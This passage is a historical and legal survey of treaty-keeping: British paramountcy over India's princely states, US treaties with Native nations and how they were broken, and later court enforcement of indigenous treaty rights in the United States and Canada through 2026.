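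Worried princes asked for an inquiry, which led to the Indian States Committee, often called the Butler Committee after its chairman. Lawyers for some of the princes argued that each treaty was a contract, so the Crown had only the powers a state had given it and needed the state's consent to acquire more. The committee accepted that the treaties were binding but held that "usage," the accumulated practice of more than a century, had extended British authority over the states, known as paramountcy. It concluded that "Paramountcy must remain paramount," but it could not define the limits of that authority.

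Because usage was treated as a source of law, a prince who did not resist one intervention helped to justify the next, and most princes could not safely resist. In 1919 a senior British official admitted that usage had grown up by a process that was "to some extent arbitrary," and that nobody had noticed at the time how it was affecting the treaties. Britain agreed in 1920 to a procedure for sending disputes to a commission with a judge and a nominee from each side, but nobody had used it by the time the committee reported in 1929.

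The committee could also point to some restraint. Britain had actively intervened in only eighteen cases in the previous ten years, and in three of them the ruler had lost his powers. Some earlier interventions had organized famine relief or suppressed infanticide and the burning of widows. A treaty that made a prince "absolute" protected him but could leave his subjects worse off. The committee accepted written statements from associations claiming to represent those subjects but refused to hear the associations in person.

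### Direct and indirect rule compared

It is hard to judge whether the princely states' remaining self-government benefited ordinary people, because Britain chose which areas to annex and may have taken the better land. Directly ruled districts had more irrigation and higher crop yields after independence, but they also had more rain, about 1,500 millimeters a year compared with 1,080 in the princely states.

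Iyer used lapse as a natural experiment to get around this. A ruler's death without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856 was mostly a matter of chance, but it raised the probability of annexation by about 67 percentage points. Among the areas not yet under direct British rule in 1848, she compared those where such a death occurred with the rest.

In 1981 and 1991, the share of villages with a middle school was about 6.1 percentage points lower in districts where a ruler had died without an heir in the years when this could lead to annexation. Such a death raised the probability of annexation by 67 points rather than 100, so she divided 6.1 by 0.67 and estimated that direct rule lowered the share by 9.1 points, compared with an average share of 25 percent across districts. By the same method, direct rule reduced the share of villages with roads by about 20 points and raised infant mortality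 in 1991 by about 27 deaths per 1,000 births. The method also showed no farming advantage for districts under direct rule.

As a check, Iyer looked at states whose rulers died heirless after 1858, when Britain no longer annexed such states, and found no significant overall gap in public services. This supports her reading, but the experiment rests on eight deaths and four annexations, and the overall result is only borderline significant after she adjusts for the small sample.

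Iyer suggests that princes governed better partly because Britain could depose them, whereas a bad British official was usually just transferred. The states where Britain had deposed a ruler did no better than directly ruled areas. But Britain may have deposed the worst rulers, so this does not show that the threat of being deposed improved the others.

Later research is mixed. Cato Institute (2021) used satellite images of nighttime lights to measure growth since the economic reforms of 1991, and found it about 2 percent a year lower in directly ruled areas. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, found that the gaps in schools, health centers and roads had closed by 2001, probably because Indian governments had worked to equalize access. They also cite studies in which directly ruled areas have more private investment and less unequal landholding.

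### When Britain left

The princes had worried for years about what would happen to their treaties if Britain handed power to Indians. In 1928 their lawyers argued that the Crown could not assign its obligations to anyone outside its control. The Indian States Committee agreed that Britain should not transfer its relationship with the princes to a government responsible to an Indian legislature unless the princes consented.

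The Indian Independence Act of 1947 ended paramountcy and the treaties on the day Britain left. Nobody inherited the duty to protect the princes, and most of their states bordered or lay inside a new India with a much larger army. Nearly all of these princes joined India, at first ceding control of only defense, foreign affairs and communications. Iyer notes that some signed under threat of military action. By 1950 India had absorbed their governments as well.

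The Nizam declared independence instead. *From Raj to Republic* (Stanford University Press) puts Hyderabad's population at around seventeen million and describes the fury of Indian nationalists, who were already facing partition. In November 1947 India and Hyderabad agreed to keep existing arrangements for a year. Each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement, while a pro-Nizam militia attacked villagers and political opponents. India invaded in September 1948, before the year was up, and Hyderabad surrendered within days. Investigators sent by the Indian government later estimated that at least 27,000 people, most of them Muslims, had died during and after the invasion.

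*Hyderabad and India*, a reader's letter published in The Spectator in October 1948, defended India by quoting Reading's words to the Nizam and called India "the de facto successor" of the British government. On this view, India had inherited Britain's supremacy over Hyderabad. The letter gave less weight to the promises Britain had made in return.

India made its own promise to the princes, who would receive privy purses in return for their states. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed these tax-free yearly payments. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated the mergers, told the assembly drafting the constitution that the princes had already carried out their side of the bargain and that the payments were India's side.

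The guarantee lasted about twenty years. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who saw the purses as an indefensible privilege in a poor country, tried to abolish them by constitutional amendment in 1970. The amendment fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the upper house by a fraction of one vote. Her government then had the president withdraw recognition from all the princes, but the Supreme Court struck down the order. She called an election and won by a landslide, and in December 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments.

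## United States treaties with Native nations, 1778–1871

The United States made its first treaty with a Native nation in 1778, when it was fighting Britain and wanted to march an army through Delaware country to attack Detroit. The Delawares agreed to let the troops pass and to send warriors with them. In return, the American commissioners guaranteed the Delawares' land. They also raised the possibility of a Native state with its own representative in Congress, but Congress never created one. White Eyes, the chief who had done the most to bring about the alliance, died within two months of the treaty, probably killed by American militiamen.

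After independence, American negotiators told several nations that had sided with Britain that the United States now owned their land by conquest. They could not enforce this claim because the new country had heavy debts and hardly any army, and Britain still held Canada. By 1790 the federal government had decided that buying land would cost less than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, wrote that the government would always rather send troops against settlers who intruded on Native land than fight an Indian war on the settlers' behalf.

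American law kept the price of Native land down. An act of 1790 made private purchases from Native nations invalid, and in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could buy their land. Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that this rule mattered because it stopped Americans from bidding against each other. In his view, the United States combined purchase, pressure and force in whatever way cost it least, which would explain why it signed so many treaties and fought relatively few battles.

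*Treaties*, David Wishart's entry in a University of Nebraska–Lincoln encyclopedia, says the balance of power changed after 1812. Earlier treaties were mostly about peace, since the United States could not defeat the nations it dealt with. As the settler population grew, treaties became the country's usual way of acquiring land.

### How a treaty was made

The president appointed commissioners, who met a nation's leaders in council. Sometimes the commissioners dealt with people who had no authority to sell land. In 1804 a few Sac and Fox men came to St. Louis to settle a murder case and ended up signing away a large tract on both sides of the Mississippi, though most of the Sacs and Foxes had never agreed to the sale. Lee (2017), in *Accounting for Conquest*, reports that the price was $2,234.50 in goods and $1,000 a year forever. The United States kept up the yearly payments for more than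 a century, until it replaced them with a lump sum of $20,000 in 1909.

Translation was another weak point. The official text was in English, and Native leaders depended on interpreters whom the government often employed. In the Pacific Northwest in the 1850s, Governor Isaac Stevens negotiated through Chinook Jargon, a trading language of a few hundred words, far too few to convey the legal distinctions in the documents the chiefs were signing.

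The commissioners had no standard text to follow. Catalano (2018), in *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground*, used a computer to identify paragraphs copied from one treaty to another, and found that 89 percent of the copying took place within two years of the earlier treaty. Commissioners usually reused recent treaties from the same region, and often their own. George Manypenny, who signed more than fifty treaties, produced a cluster of similar ones.

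A nation's rights could therefore depend on who wrote its treaty and where. The Ojibwe treaty of 1854, which Henry Gilbert helped negotiate in the Great Lakes region, protected hunting and fishing on specified lands, but Manypenny's Ojibwe treaty of 1855, signed in Washington, did not. Later that year, he and Gilbert made a treaty in Michigan that included the protection again. Catalano cannot tell whether Gilbert or the location made the difference, though he finds that treaties signed in Washington were less likely to protect fishing.

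The Senate then had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and it could change the terms after the Native leaders had gone home. In 1851 commissioners at Fort Laramie, in what is now Wyoming, promised the Plains nations annual payments for fifty years. The Senate cut this to ten years, with another five at the president's discretion. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *American Indian Treaties Portal*, nobody had published a correct text of the final agreement before the portal proposed one.

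After a treaty was ratified, the House of Representatives still had to approve the money for it, and federal agents then had to deliver the goods or cash. Payments could arrive late or not at all, and Wishart describes many of the goods and services as poor.

The House of Representatives resented paying for treaties in which it had no say. In 1871 it got a sentence added to a spending bill to end treaty-making with Native nations. The act left existing treaties in force, and the government kept negotiating similar documents, now called agreements, which both houses of Congress approved.

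Published counts of the treaties differ depending on what they include. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln counts 375 that the State Department recognizes. Seven of these date from British rule, so the United States made 368. The political scientist Arthur Spirling counts almost 600 documents because he includes treaties that never took effect and later agreements, executive orders and statutes that transferred Native land. The 368 are the better starting point for calculating what share of its treaties the United States broke, since an unratified treaty never legally bound it.

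### When the terms became harsher

Spirling analyzed these documents in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012) to find out why the terms got worse. He digitized documents from 1784 to 1911 and measured how similar each pair was by the short strings of characters they shared. He then looked for the single scale that best accounted for the differences. Documents about peace and friendship fell toward one end, and those in which nations gave up land and resources fell toward the other. He called this scale harshness and checked it against the documents' wording.

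Spirling found that treaty terms became harsher for Native nations in the 1820s, when the United States was gaining a decisive economic and military advantage. They changed little in 1871, when the House gained a say. This suggests that relative power affected the terms more than which American politicians controlled the process.

In a summary of his work, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling concludes that institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. His evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. The 1871 reform changed which American politicians approved an agreement, and very few Native people could vote for any of them. It did not add or remove a court, an outside guarantor or an ally, so it provides little evidence about whether those would have helped.

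A treaty's harshness score also depends on its terms, whether or not the government kept them. A treaty that took a nation's land for a tiny annuity would score as harsh even if the government paid on time for a hundred years.

The land figures fit Spirling's explanation. Lee studied the Louisiana Territory, the huge region west of the Mississippi that the United States bought from France in 1803. What France sold was mostly the exclusive right to acquire the land from its Native owners. Lee found 222 cessions there between 1804 and 1970, covering 576 million acres:

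| Period | Land acquired from Native nations in the Louisiana Territory |
|---|---|
| During the 1820s | 70.4 million acres |
| Up to the start of the Civil War in 1861 | More than half of the eventual total |
| Up to 1871 | Nearly 77 percent of the total |
| During the whole nineteenth century | 97.9 percent of the total |
| During the 1950s | 407,500 acres |

The total is larger than the territory itself because the United States bought some land more than once. It moved eastern nations onto land it had already acquired from others, then acquired that land again from them. The number of treaties is a poor guide to how much land changed hands. For example, the United States made two more acquisitions in the 1950s than in the 1820s but gained less than one percent as much land.

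### New Echota, 1835

By the 1830s Georgia wanted the land of the Cherokees, who had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution. Georgia claimed authority over them and continued to do so after the Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). President Andrew Jackson wanted the Cherokees to move west.

The Cherokee government refused to sell its land. In December 1835 an American commissioner, John Schermerhorn, invited Cherokees to a meeting at New Echota, their former capital, and announced that he would count anyone who stayed away as consenting. A few hundred of the nation's about 16,500 people came, and some twenty men signed a treaty giving up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi. Cherokee leaders sent the Senate a protest with thousands of signatures, but the Senate approved the treaty, reaching the required two-thirds majority by a single vote.

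The signers were not simply bribed or foolish. Major Ridge and his son John thought that the Cherokees would lose the land in any case and should get what they could for it. The treaty's main promises fared as follows:

- **Payment.** The United States promised $5 million for the land and also agreed to pay for the move. It paid the $5 million but charged removal costs to the Cherokees' fund. In 1906 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $1.1 million, with interest going back to 1838.
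- **Protection before the move.** The Cherokees had two years to leave, and the United States was to protect their property until then. Georgia had already given away many of their farms in a lottery, and the winners drove families out. In 1836 the Ridges themselves complained to Jackson.
- **A right to stay.** Cherokees who wanted to remain could become citizens and claim 160 acres each. Jackson objected, and a supplementary agreement canceled the land claims before the Senate voted.
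- **A western homeland.** The Cherokees received seven million acres in the west, which the United States promised never to include in a state or territory without their consent. Congress abolished the Cherokee courts in 1898, and the land became part of Oklahoma in 1907.
- **A voice in Congress.** The Cherokees were entitled to a delegate in the House whenever Congress provided for one. The Cherokee Nation named its first delegate in 2019, after Congress had left the clause unused for 184 years.

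Most Cherokees had not moved by the 1838 deadline. The army rounded them up and sent them west on the Trail of Tears. A common estimate is that 4,000 died.

The promise about the western homeland lasted a surprisingly long time, roughly sixty years. Few settlers wanted the land in 1835, so the United States gave up little by keeping the promise at first. It broke down in the late nineteenth century, when railroads and settlers had reached the territory and keeping it meant giving up much more.

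### Fort Laramie, 1868

The Lakotas, the western branch of the Sioux, had much more leverage than the Cherokees. In the 1860s they and their allies fought the army over a road through their hunting grounds to the Montana goldfields, and the United States decided to give up the road. It therefore made real concessions in the treaty signed at Fort Laramie in 1868, and within months it had closed the road and abandoned the forts along it.

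The United States also reserved what is now western South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux. It promised to keep unauthorized people out and to supply clothing for thirty years and food for four. Article 12 made any future cession invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. This requirement was meant to stop a small group from selling the land, as had happened at New Echota.

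In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. Troops at first turned back some of the miners who followed. The government offered $6 million for the hills, but the Sioux refused. In November 1875 President Grant privately decided that the army would stop turning miners back. The government then ordered the bands still hunting off the reservation to report to government agencies, and went to war with those that did not.

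The food clause gave the government another way to apply pressure. By 1876 the four years of promised rations were over and hunting could no longer support most of the Sioux, so many depended on food that the United States had no treaty duty to supply. In August Congress voted to stop the rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Manypenny, who had written many treaties in the 1850s, led the commission sent to collect signatures. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed, but Congress took the land anyway in February 1877, more than seven million acres according to Lee, and promised rations in return. The Sioux have refused the money that the Supreme Court awarded them in 1980.

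Article 12 failed because the Sioux had no way to enforce it. The rule set a clear test that might have stopped a dishonest commissioner. The United States plainly failed the test, but Congress could pass a law that ignored the result. The Kiowas and Comanches had obtained the same three-quarters rule in 1867. Congress opened their reservation to settlers in 1900, although the government's own count showed too few signatures, and in 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress had the power to override the treaty.

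### California and Canandaigua

In 1851 and early 1852, federal commissioners signed eighteen treaties with more than a hundred nations in California. The nations agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. Some of the land they were to keep contained gold. California's senators opposed the treaties, and one of them, John Weller, argued that once miners wanted to dig there, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders." The Senate rejected all eighteen in 1852 and kept them secret until 1905. The nations lost the 8.5 million acres as well and received no payment for any of the land.

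These eighteen treaties never came into force, so no tally of broken treaties would include them. But the Native signatories had negotiated with official representatives of the United States and had good reason to think they had a deal. A weaker party is at serious risk if it must commit before the stronger one has finished deciding.

The United States signed the Treaty of Canandaigua with the Six Nations, or Haudenosaunee, of New York in 1794. It was fighting a confederacy of nations in the Ohio country and did not want the Six Nations to join in. It promised them $4,500 a year forever in clothing, livestock, tools and other goods, and it still delivers cloth every year. The amount has never risen with prices, so each person's share is now very small. Many Haudenosaunee value the cloth because, by delivering it, the United States acknowledges that the treaty is still in force.

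The United States kept its main promise at Canandaigua, which was about land, much less well. It recognized the nations' reservations as their property and promised never to claim them. In 1795 New York State bought large parts of the Oneida, Onondaga and Cayuga reservations without the federal approval that the law required, and the federal government did not stop it. In the 1960s the United States itself flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land behind a dam. By the grades used for Athens and Britain, Canandaigua was partly kept, since the United States did keep the promise that required almost nothing of it.

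### How the government broke its promises

The government broke many treaties by failing to restrain its own citizens. In 1786 Kentucky militiamen attacked the town of a Shawnee chief who had recently made peace. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, he was carrying only his copy of the treaty and an American flag when they killed him. George Washington told the Senate in 1789 that treaties should be "executed with fidelity," as quoted by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. An act of 1807 let the army remove squatters, but presidents seldom used it. Squatters gained votes as their numbers grew, and in 1841 Congress gave them a permanent right to buy, before auction, public land they had settled. Even a sparse settler population in one county made Native nations in the next more likely to cede their land soon.

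A president could sign a treaty sincerely and still not be able to guarantee that it would be kept, because his successors would have had to send soldiers against American voters to protect Native people who could not vote.

Late or missing annuities did less lasting damage in most cases, but they could be disastrous for people who had given up their hunting grounds and had no other income. The Dakotas of Minnesota sold most of their land in 1851 in return for annual payments, much of which went to traders who said the Dakotas owed them money. By the summer of 1862 the crops had failed and the payment was late. Traders refused to sell food on credit, and some Dakotas went to war. The payment, in gold, reached a nearby fort a day after the killing began. Congress canceled the treaties the next year and used part of the annuity money to compensate settlers.

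In other cases the United States forced a nation to replace its treaty with a new one. In 1861 it withdrew its troops from Indian Territory, now Oklahoma, although it had promised to protect the nations there. Several of them then made treaties with the Confederacy. After the Civil War, federal negotiators said these nations had forfeited their rights by doing so and demanded new terms. In 1866 the Seminoles had to accept a treaty that was formally a sale by mutual consent. They sold more than two million acres for 15 cents an acre, then paid 50 cents an acre for 200,000 acres that the United States had just bought from the Creeks for 30 cents an acre.

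The government could also take land outright, as it did in the Black Hills. The Poncas, a small nation in what is now Nebraska, lost their land through a mistake. In 1868 the commissioners at Fort Laramie included the Ponca reservation in the land they guaranteed to the Sioux, although the United States had already guaranteed it to the Poncas. The government did not correct the error, and in 1877 it forced the Poncas to move to Indian Territory. Yet it had been unusually generous with a smaller promise in the Ponca treaty of 1858. Lee reports that it made payments for a mill for seventeen years when the treaty required only ten.

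### Did the United States pay in good faith?

Felix Cohen, who founded American Indian law as a field of study, wrote in 1947 that the United States had bought nearly all of its land from its Native owners and had "consistently sought" to treat them fairly, though it sometimes failed. The historian Francis Paul Prucha also thought the treaties and statutes showed a sincere wish to protect Native rights.

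In 1817 Lewis Cass, the governor of Michigan Territory, told surveyors to respect the sites of Native villages and, if possible, to satisfy the people living there. When the government later pressed Michigan's nations to go west, most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 some were living on land they had bought with savings from their annuities. Lee calculates in *Louisiana Purchases* that the United States spent about 12 cents of every federal dollar on the conquest of Native land between 1790 and 1890.

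But Cohen's figures are unreliable. He said the United States had paid Native nations more than twenty times the $15 million it paid France for Louisiana, or over $300 million, and scholars repeated this for seventy years. Lee traced the figure through Cohen's papers and found that he had guessed. In January 1945 Cohen put payments for the whole country at between $500 million and $1 billion, and a year later his figure was a "conservative estimate" of $800 million. He was trying to persuade Congress to create the Indian Claims Commission, which would hear the nations' complaints, and he wanted the remaining debt to look small. He privately admitted he had overstated the country's standards.

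Lee estimates from federal audits that the original payments for the 222 Louisiana cessions totaled a little over $188 million, or 31 cents an acre on average. The median was 3.4 cents. Lawsuits and settlements later added more than $2.4 billion, most of it in the last few decades.

Cohen and Prucha were right that the United States usually bought land from Native nations instead of seizing it, and that many officials meant what they promised. Neither fact makes the prices fair, because the nations had only one possible buyer.

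### Did the United States break every treaty?

The saying is false if it means that the United States broke every promise. The country still delivers the Canandaigua cloth, and Lee notes that it still pays the Pawnees $30,000 a year for ten million acres they gave up in 1857. The saying is probably false even if it means only that the country broke at least one promise in every treaty. The 1815 treaty between the United States and the Omahas promised little more than peace and friendship, and the two never fought a war.

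A better version of the claim is that the United States broke most of its guarantees of land. This may well be true, and several of the treaties above are examples. But no one seems to have traced what happened to the main promises in all 368.

The closest thing to a count of broken treaties comes from the Indian Claims Commission, which sat from 1946 to 1978. According to Lee, 58 percent of the 550 claims it completed ended in an award. This percentage doesn't measure the share of treaties that the United States broke, because nations chose which claims to bring and one treaty could lead to several claims. Also, some awards were for land the government had taken without any treaty, and others were for treaties under which the government had paid everything it promised but had promised far too little.

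## Late court enforcement of indigenous treaties in the United States and Canada

A treaty remains in force even when a government ignores it, and in the United States it remains law until Congress repeals it. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, the framers of the Constitution made treaties supreme partly to keep the states out of Indian policy. Since the 1970s, judges in the United States and Canada have used old treaties to award indigenous peoples fish, money and legal authority that governments had withheld for a century or more.

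The judges who hear treaty claims belong to the state that broke the treaties. In 1823 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of the conqueror" could not deny a title won by conquest. For a long time, treaty nations gained little by going to court, even when they won.

### Worcester and Lone Wolf

In 1831 Georgia sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary living among the Cherokees, to four years of hard labor because he had no state license to live there. The Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, since federal treaties recognized the Cherokees as a self-governing nation. Georgia refused to free him. The Court had no quick way to compel a state, and President Jackson did nothing to help. The governor released Worcester in 1833 after he gave up his legal fight.

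In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), a Kiowa leader named Lone Wolf sued to keep settlers off the Kiowa reservation, which Congress had opened to them without the signatures the treaty required. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that Congress could abrogate a treaty with a Native nation by passing a later law. It refused to examine whether the Kiowas had consented, and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith.

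Congress still has this power, but later decisions made it harder to use. Judges now look for clear evidence that Congress considered the treaty right and chose to override it. If Congress takes land that a treaty guaranteed, the government must also pay for it.

### How judges read an old treaty

Worcester did little for the Cherokees, but judges still use the method of interpretation Marshall applied in the case. *Indian Canon Originalism* (2013), a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes how he read the Cherokee treaty of 1785. Its English text called Cherokee land hunting ground "allotted" to them, which could mean that the United States owned the land and was letting them use it. Marshall doubted that the chiefs, who could not read English, would have understood the word that way, so he took the clause to draw a boundary between two nations. Another clause let American officials manage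 all Cherokee affairs as they thought proper. Marshall limited this to trade because he did not believe the Cherokees had meant to give up governing themselves.

Lawyers call the resulting rules the Indian canon of construction. Under these rules, judges should read a treaty as the Native signatories would have understood it, and interpret it liberally and resolve ambiguities in their favor. Judges should also assume that a Native nation kept its property and self-government unless the text clearly provides otherwise.

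The Supreme Court has defended the canon of reading treaties as the tribes understood them, both as protection for a weak people and as respect for tribal sovereignty. Some judges find the first reason condescending, and the second has no explicit basis in the Constitution. *Indian Canon Originalism* offers a simpler defense, that the canon is the most faithful way to recover a treaty's original meaning. In ordinary contract cases, courts also tend to read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and the United States drafted nearly all of these treaties.

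In 2001, however, the Supreme Court treated the canon as a guide that "need not be conclusive," and some scholars fear it has become little more than a tiebreaker. It would not have helped the Kiowas, because Congress had plainly decided to open their reservation.

### Half of the salmon

In 1854 and 1855 Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, persuaded Native nations there to cede most of their land. They kept small reservations and the right to fish at their "usual and accustomed" places "in common with" the territory's citizens. Salmon was their staple food, and settlers were still so few that nobody needed to divide the catch.

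By the 1960s, commercial boats were taking most of the salmon before the fish reached the rivers where the tribes had their nets. Washington State argued that the treaty phrase "in common with" gave Native people only the same rights as everyone else, so they had to obey the state's fishing rules. State officers arrested Billy Frank Jr., a Nisqually fisherman, more than fifty times.

The federal government sued the state on the tribes' behalf in 1970, and Judge George Boldt decided the case in February 1974. He studied records of the negotiations and what the treaties' English words meant in the 1850s. Under the state's reading, the tribes had given up their land for a right that any newcomer could have for free. Boldt concluded that the two sides had agreed to share the fish equally. Stevens's use of Chinook Jargon now counted against the state, because the state could not reasonably hold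 the tribes to distinctions that nobody had been able to translate.

Boldt's rule first sets aside the fish needed for spawning. If a million salmon return and 400,000 must spawn, 600,000 are left to catch, and the tribes may take up to 300,000 of them. Before the decision, the tribes took perhaps 5 percent of the catch. Much of the loss fell on commercial fishermen who had bought boats and licenses in good faith.

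Many of those fishermen kept fishing illegally, and protesters hanged Boldt in effigy. Washington's supreme court held that state officials could not divide the fish as he had ordered. Boldt then took over regulation of the fishery, and federal officers patrolled the water. A federal appeals court wrote that, apart from some desegregation cases, the resistance was the century's most concerted effort to frustrate a federal court's decree. In 1979 the Supreme Court largely upheld Boldt's ruling, but it capped the tribes' share at half the catch and allowed that share to be reduced if they needed less for a "moderate living." By the mid-1980s the tribes were catching about half the fish.

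The tribes' share of the catch would be worth little if the salmon disappeared, so in 2001 they sued Washington State over its culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads. Many of them kept salmon from reaching their spawning grounds. Washington argued that the treaties did not oblige it to protect fish habitat. The appeals court thought this would let the state block every salmon stream running into Puget Sound and still claim to be honoring the treaties. In 2018 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left in place an order to replace hundreds of culverts at a cost of billions of dollars but set no national precedent.

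On the Columbia River, four tribes with similar treaties relied on a political agreement instead. In December 2023 the Biden administration promised more than $1 billion for salmon recovery and tribal energy projects, and the tribes and their allies paused a long-running lawsuit over federal dams. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in June 2025, and the plaintiffs went back to court. A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum far more easily than a state can escape a court order based on a treaty.

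### Money for the Black Hills

The Sioux sued over the taking of the Black Hills in 1923 and got a final judgment 57 years later. An 1863 law had barred treaty claims from the federal claims court, so they could sue only after Congress passed a special act in 1920. They lost in 1942 and tried again before the Indian Claims Commission. In 1978 Congress had to pass another law so that the earlier defeat would not block their claim.

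In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the United States had taken the Black Hills without fair payment. It refused to presume, as it had in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, that Congress had acted in good faith, and it did not accept the rations promised in 1877 as a fair price. The Sioux were entitled to $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus 5 percent simple interest a year, for a total of about $105 million. With compound interest at the same rate, the total would have been about $2.6 billion.

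The Sioux refused the money because accepting it would have meant treating the Black Hills as sold. The award has grown to well over $1 billion. The courts could offer only money, and a bill introduced in 1985 to return about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the hills never passed.

### McGirt and the decisions that narrowed it

Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of sex crimes, argued that the state had no right to try him because the crimes took place on the Creek reservation. Oklahoma replied that the reservation no longer existed. Congress had divided the Creeks' common land into private plots around 1900, most of the plots had passed to outsiders, and the state had prosecuted people there for a century.

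The Supreme Court ruled for McGirt by five votes to four in 2020. Treaties of the 1830s had promised the Creeks the land, and no act of Congress had clearly ended the reservation. "Because Congress has not said otherwise, we hold the government to its word," Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote. The majority held that Oklahoma's long practice could not replace an act of Congress, whereas British officials in India had argued that long practice could change what a treaty meant.

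State courts soon recognized the neighboring nations' reservations too, so reservations covered about 43 percent of Oklahoma. The ruling did not change who owned private land. It mainly determined who could prosecute crimes. In 2021 a state court refused to apply it to convictions that were already final.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with the *McGirt* majority, died two months after the decision. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), her successor joined the four *McGirt* dissenters to let states prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Court held five to four that the Navajo treaty of 1868 reserved water for the reservation but did not oblige the United States to take active steps to secure it. In 2025 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend *McGirt* to taxation and required a Creek woman who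 lived and worked on the reservation to pay state income tax.

### Canada's constitution and the Marshall case

Canada's Parliament could once override treaties by ordinary law, as the U.S. Congress still can. Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, changed this by recognizing and affirming "existing aboriginal and treaty rights." Governments may still limit a treaty right, but they must justify the limit in court, and no legislature can abolish the right with an ordinary statute. The word "existing" excludes rights that the Crown had lawfully extinguished before 1982.

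Canadian judges also resolve ambiguities in favor of the indigenous signatories. But they look for what both sides intended, and they choose the reading that best reconciles the interests both sides had when they signed.

In 1993 Donald Marshall Jr., a Mi'kmaq man from Nova Scotia, caught 463 pounds of eels without a license and sold them for $787.10. In court he relied on treaties of 1760 and 1761, in which the Mi'kmaq had promised to trade only at British trading posts. The written promise restricted the Mi'kmaq, but in 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada used records of the negotiations to conclude that it also implied a right, since a promise to bring goods to the posts made little sense unless the Mi'kmaq could catch something to sell. The court held that they could fish and trade for a "moderate livelihood."

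Non-Native fishermen destroyed Mi'kmaq lobster traps within weeks of the first judgment. In a second judgment two months after the first, the Court refused to rehear the case but stressed the government's power to regulate the fishery. Critics saw this as a retreat. The federal government then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on licenses, boats and training for indigenous communities, but it did not settle what counts as a moderate livelihood. In 2020 the dispute turned violent again, and arsonists burned down a building that stored Mi'kmaq lobster.

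### The four-dollar annuity

In 1850 the Anishinaabe of the upper Great Lakes ceded more than 100,000 square kilometers under two treaties, one for Lake Huron and one for Lake Superior. The annuities were £600 and £500, or less than $2 a person. The Crown promised to raise them if revenue from the land allowed it to do so without loss. But the treaties limited each person's share to £1 a year (about $4 at the time) unless the Queen chose to grant more.

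The Crown raised the payments to $4 a person in 1875 and never raised them again. In 2017, when the two groups had some 43,000 members, paying everyone would have cost about $174,000 a year. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada called the $4 payments "a mockery" of the treaty promise. By then, Canada and Ontario no longer denied the breach.

The Anishinaabe had argued that the £1 ($4) limit applied only to what each person received, so the total owed to the chiefs and their people could rise without a cap. The judges rejected this reading. The Crown had to pay up to $4 when it could afford to, and anything more was at its discretion. But it had to use that discretion honorably, and courts could review the result. For almost 150 years, the Crown had not considered an increase.

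Ontario also argued that the claims came too late. The judges held that the province's time limits covered only listed kinds of lawsuit, such as personal injury suits, and that a claim for breach of a treaty was a constitutional matter not on the list.

The Lake Huron nations had already settled for $10 billion in 2023. For Lake Superior, the Supreme Court of Canada gave the Crown six months to negotiate a settlement or set the amount itself. According to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's decision in *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), Canada and Ontario offered a combined $3 billion, and the twelve nations asked for $35.7 billion. In January 2025 the two governments set the amount at $3.6 billion.

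Most of the gap came from different estimates of what the Crown had earned. CP24's *Judge affirms $3.6B treaty settlement for First Nations in northwestern Ont* (2026) reports that Canada started from $11.2 billion in minerals and allowed the nations 27 percent, or about $3 billion, before increasing its own half. The nations estimated resource revenue at $56.9 billion, plus about $20 billion in taxes. In February 2026 Justice Patricia Hennessy upheld the $3.6 billion as within the range of honorable results. She criticized the governments for sending negotiators who could not make decisions, but did not blame them alone for the failure to agree.

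Based on 2017 membership, the awards come to roughly $334,000 per person for Lake Huron and $266,000 for Lake Superior. Both are far more than $4 a year, but the party that broke the treaty chose the Lake Superior amount itself, and the judge reviewed only whether that amount was defensible.

### Alberta's vote on leaving Canada

The Crown signed Treaties 7 and 8 with First Nations in 1877 and 1899, before Alberta became a province. After separatists proposed a referendum on independence, a provincial judge ruled in December 2025 that secession would violate both treaties. According to Mondaq's *Secession Referendum Halted*, the judge reasoned that secession would remove Canada as the treaty partner without First Nations' consent, and that a foreign state could not take over the Crown's obligations. Secession would also turn provincial boundaries that cross treaty land into international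 borders.

Alberta's law had allowed citizens to force a referendum only on proposals that respected the constitution. The province then repealed that test, and its chief electoral officer approved a similar question. Separatists gathered nearly 302,000 signatures. Several First Nations sued, and Alberta's lawyer argued that the province needed to consult them only if the separatists won and the province began to act on the result. On May 13, 2026, Justice Shaina Leonard threw out the petition, writing that "No consultation occurred," as quoted in Narcity's *Judge quashes Alberta separation petition in favour of First Nations*.

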